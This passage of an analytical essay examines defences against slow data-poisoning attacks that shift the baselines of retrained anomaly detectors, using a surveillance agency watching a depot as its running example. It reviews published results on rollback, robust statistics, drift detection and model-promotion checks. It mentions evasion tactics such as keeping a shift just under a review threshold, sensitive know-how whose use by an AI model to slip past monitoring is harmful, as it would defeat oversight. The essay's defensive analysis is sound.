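Kloft and Laskov's safeguard restores a safe earlier model when false alarms pass a limit. They warn that setting the limit too low would lead to a "quasi-permanent shutdown" of updates, while setting it too high would let an attack through. To choose the limit, they simulated attacks of up to 10,000 steps and tracked the false-alarm rate on 500 innocent web requests kept out of training.

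The safeguard fails for an own-history baseline because no innocent people are in the data. An agency could instead run each new model on the group's own old weeks to see whether its former routine still counts as normal. At the depot, the baseline reaches 125 in the seventh month. If the model accepted anything within 20 units either side, it would accept weeks between 105 and 145, and would flag an ordinary week of 100 from the first month as unusually quiet.

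This test detects a baseline that has shifted but can miss one that has widened. If erratic traffic had widened the accepted range to 90–160, the old weeks would still fall within it. The agency would also need to compare the widths of the old and current ranges.

Restoring an old model also discards what has been learned since then about harmless change, so the alarms over new jobs and new customers return. If the shift began earlier than the agency thinks, the agency will restore a baseline that has already moved.

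### Robust statistics

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2009, changes how the model learns rather than the data it learns from. It adapts Lakhina and colleagues' detector for internet backbone traffic, which measured variation by variance. A few extreme values can change variance a great deal, so ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. It also uses medians to set the alarm threshold.

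If a depot has seven weeks of 100 units and two of 160, the mean is about 113 but the median is still 100. An attacker has to control about half of the data to move a median as far as they like.

According to Rubinstein and colleagues, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could make the original detector miss 38% of floods, about ten times its normal miss rate, by raising average traffic by 10%. In an example with 35% poisoning, the original detector's main direction swung towards the attacked route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Without poisoning, the two detectors had similar rates of missed floods and false alarms.

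Medians offer much less protection when the watched group supplies all the data. If the depot's traffic climbs steadily from 101 to 109 over nine weeks, the mean and the median are both 105. The median has no outliers to resist, because each week's traffic is close to that of the weeks around it. ANTIDOTE is better suited to pooled data in which the attacker is a minority.

The research also left out benign drift, the hardest part of the problem. Rubinstein and colleagues ran their multi-week slow attack on simulated traffic that did not drift from week to week, because the original detector did not work consistently on six months of real traffic. They acknowledge that a learner cannot tell benign drift from poisoning when traffic does drift. Their test was a fair way to expose the original detector's weakness, since the detector failed even without drift, but it can't measure how many benign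 changes a defence would mistake for attacks.

### Learning to recognise frog-boiling

In 2011, Becker, Seibert and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, tried to detect the attack that Chan-Tin and colleagues had used against network coordinate systems. They trained software on examples labelled "attack" or "no attack". The software used seven measurements based on the typical error in the network's estimates: its current level, how much it had changed over one, two, three and four time steps, and whether the change was speeding up or slowing down.

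In a simulation of 1,740 computers, Becker and colleagues' decision trees identified 98% to 99% of the frog-boiling periods and wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of the normal ones. On 500 real computers, the trees identified 96% to 98% and wrongly flagged 3% to 5%. Slowing the simulated attack by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 barely changed the results.

That last result is suspicious, because an attack a thousand times slower should leave much less trace. The design of the test may explain it. Attacks began only after the first 30% of each simulated run, and the network was still settling at the start, so the software could have learned to tell early periods from late ones. Becker and colleagues also drew the training and test examples at random from the same run, so most test examples had close neighbours in the training data.

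The method also needs plenty of data from before the attack. When only 5–8% of a simulated run was free of attacks, the decision trees wrongly flagged 33–48% of normal periods. On the real network, they wrongly flagged 52–95%. When half of the run was free of attacks, these rates fell to 2–4% in the simulation and 5–14% on the real network.

A surveillance agency would have trouble with both requirements. It may not know which periods were clean, and it has no publicly known examples of a real baseline shift to learn from. It could create artificial ones, but the software would then learn to recognise what the agency imagines an attack looks like.

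### What recent drift detectors can distinguish

More recently, researchers have tested attacks that must get past a drift detector as well as the main model. Yang and colleagues used a drift detector to rank new software by how much it differed from the training data, and assumed that defenders would inspect the 500 highest-ranked files by hand. The attacker had to make malware look harmless to a classifier and keep it out of those 500.

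Larger alterations were better at fooling the classifier, but they could also make a file more likely to be flagged by CADE, a drift detector that measures distance from the centre of each class. Adding more poisoned training files could also raise the risk of detection. In one setting, increasing them from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance between the attacker's malware and the centre of the harmless class, from 1.15 to 2.33, because the network behind the detector had to spread the poisoned files out to tell them apart.

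The benefit may not extend to slow shifts, because Yang and colleagues did not test a gradual series of retrainings, and a frog-boiling attacker avoids large alterations. Inspection was also laborious. The 500 files made up 8% of a month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other. The drift detector only measured unfamiliarity, so a human had to work out whether an unfamiliar file was malicious or merely new.

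The alarm counts in *Online AutoML*, which found almost no overlap between drift alarms and poisoned samples, raise further doubt about using such alarms to identify poisoning. One learner set off 13 drift alarms on clean data, 13 when 40% of the training labels were wrong and 10 when all of them were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 94% on clean data to 6% with all the labels wrong. Another learner set off no alarms on clean data, 15 with 40% of the labels wrong and 10 with all of them wrong. An operator who saw ten alarms could not have told from the number alone whether anyone had poisoned the data.

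The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. If 40% of the samples were poisoned at random, about ten of the 24 alarms should have fallen on poisoned samples by chance, but only one did. There was no overlap even when every training label was wrong. The study probably compared alarms on the model's later output with the positions of poisoned samples in separate training data. It also leaves repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

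Neither study provides a way to tell deliberate change from ordinary change. A drift alarm can prompt an investigation, but investigators need other evidence to explain the change.

### Approving a new baseline

A drift alarm doesn't show that a new model would be better, either. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) separates whether network traffic has changed from whether a particular retrained model should replace the current one. Checking the new model on labelled data before installing it helped when that model had been at a disadvantage, for example because it had less training data, but had no benefit on average when the two models were on equal terms.

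In all thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model did at least as well as never updating. That supports regular retraining under the conditions tested, but the comparison covered ordinary drift, and a slowly poisoned model could do very well on such a check. At the depot, the old model would flag all four of last month's weeks and the new one would flag none. If no attack had taken place that month, the old model would appear to have raised four false alarms and the new one would look better.

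The check therefore needs examples of what the agency wants to catch. It could add a simulated surge to data from old, ordinary weeks and test whether the new model still flags it. At the depot, the reviewer would see that a surge to 138 units sets off the original model but not the one from the sixth month.

A person who approves retraining should also see this month's baseline beside both last month's and a dated copy from a year ago. If the screen shows only the last two months, the reviewer sees a rise of 5 units every time and has little reason to object. The year-old copy makes the accumulated change obvious. For a simple model, the copy need only contain the baseline, the threshold and the normal range, so it takes almost no storage.

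The reviewers' time costs more. An agency that retrained 2,000 models monthly would need about 330 hours a month to spend ten minutes reviewing each one, roughly the work of two full-time staff. It could limit review to baselines that had moved a set distance from the dated copy, but a group that kept its shift just under that distance would then escape review.

Reviewers also need evidence about the cause of a change from a source independent of the model. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating malware detector got worse because it retrained on its own unverified labels. An analyst who marks a week as harmless because the model gave it a low score would create the same problem.

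### What official guidance covers

The joint guidance on AI data security from NSA and its partners recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity with cryptographic hashes, and digitally signing any revisions. These measures would protect the dated copies of old baselines from tampering. They would not stop the shift, because the lorries really did visit the depot and the records are accurate. The decision to retrain a model that watches a capable opponent should not rest on the guidance's rule of thumb that gradual change is usually drift.

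NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes two broad defences against poisoning meant to degrade a model: cleaning the training data and using training methods that resist bad data. Cleaning usually relies on poisoned samples looking different from the rest, but the small steps of a slow shift do not stand out. An agency could follow both documents carefully and still need a fixed reference.

### Indicators that do not wear out

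Repeating an activity makes it less unusual against a baseline, but does not lower a capability indicator, which measures what a group could do with the people and equipment it has in place. If a depot has enough loaded lorries to supply an attack tonight, that is true no matter how often it has had them before.

Such indicators would catch a shift that ended in a dangerous concentration of forces, even if every detector had come to treat it as normal. They would miss small operations that need little equipment, and they depend on someone judging the capability correctly. Southern Command's worst case before October 2023 was about 70 attackers, far fewer than actually came. The indicators can also indicate a threat indefinitely. An army that holds large exercises near a border every summer has the capability to attack every summer, so defenders still need evidence about its intentions.

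An agency can test how much of a slow shift its own system would miss. It would take copies of real historical records, add a gradual rise at several speeds, retrain the model on its usual schedule, and record how far the behaviour had moved before anyone raised an alarm. IARPA's HAYSTAC programme already inserts known activities into simulated cities. This test would add retraining between insertions.

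The agency should also run the same detectors on known harmless changes, such as a new contract or a change of shift, to count the false alarms. Without this half of the test, it could make any detector look good by lowering the threshold. The agency would also need to protect the results, since knowing which speeds of change go unnoticed would help the people under surveillance. A rehearsal can only test detectors against shifts that its designers thought of.

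### Reviewers can get used to things too

Most of these safeguards rely on a person to review an alarm or an update, and people can be conditioned to expect harmless ones. A reviewer who has approved forty harmless updates will probably look less carefully at the next one. If the fixed reference flags 100 harmless depots for every hostile one, its own false alarms condition reviewers to dismiss it.

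Awareness alone does not adequately answer this serious objection. An Israeli general who had described how Hamas might disguise an attack still misread the signs on the night. Rotating reviewers could help, because a new reviewer who sees the dated copy has not watched the change build up. But a new reviewer also knows less about which changes are normal for that depot.

Rehearsals are a more practical check. Supervisors can occasionally slip a simulated shift into the reviewers' ordinary work, then measure how many the reviewers miss and whether that number grows over time. The reviewers would also see some correct alarms, which are rare in this work. The simulated cases would have to stay separate from live operations so that nobody acted against a real group because of a simulated shift.

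A baseline that shifts unnoticed leaves almost nothing in the log. If a reviewer, even a tired one, checks each step against a dated copy of the baseline before approving it, a second reader can later use the record to see the whole rise and the reasons given for accepting it.

### The privacy cost

Almost every improvement in detection requires more information about more people, most of them harmless. Comparing current behavior with behavior a year ago requires data from that time. Comparing one suspicious depot with its peers requires similar observation of forty-nine others. Gathering independent evidence might mean reading contracts or recruiting informants. An alarm set off by an innocent change, such as a new job, could also lead to an investigation.

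Old records also remain sensitive. In the home-sensor study by Mahmood and colleagues, old records could still be used to identify people after losing most of their value for prediction. Keeping records longer would therefore preserve much of the privacy risk for diminishing benefit.

An agency can reduce this burden by keeping dated summaries and deleting the detailed movements behind them. A stored average and normal range are enough for a fixed reference or a cumulative sum, but not for running a new model on old weeks or simulating a slow shift in real records. If the agency later suspects that a summary was wrong when it was made, it will have nothing to check it against.
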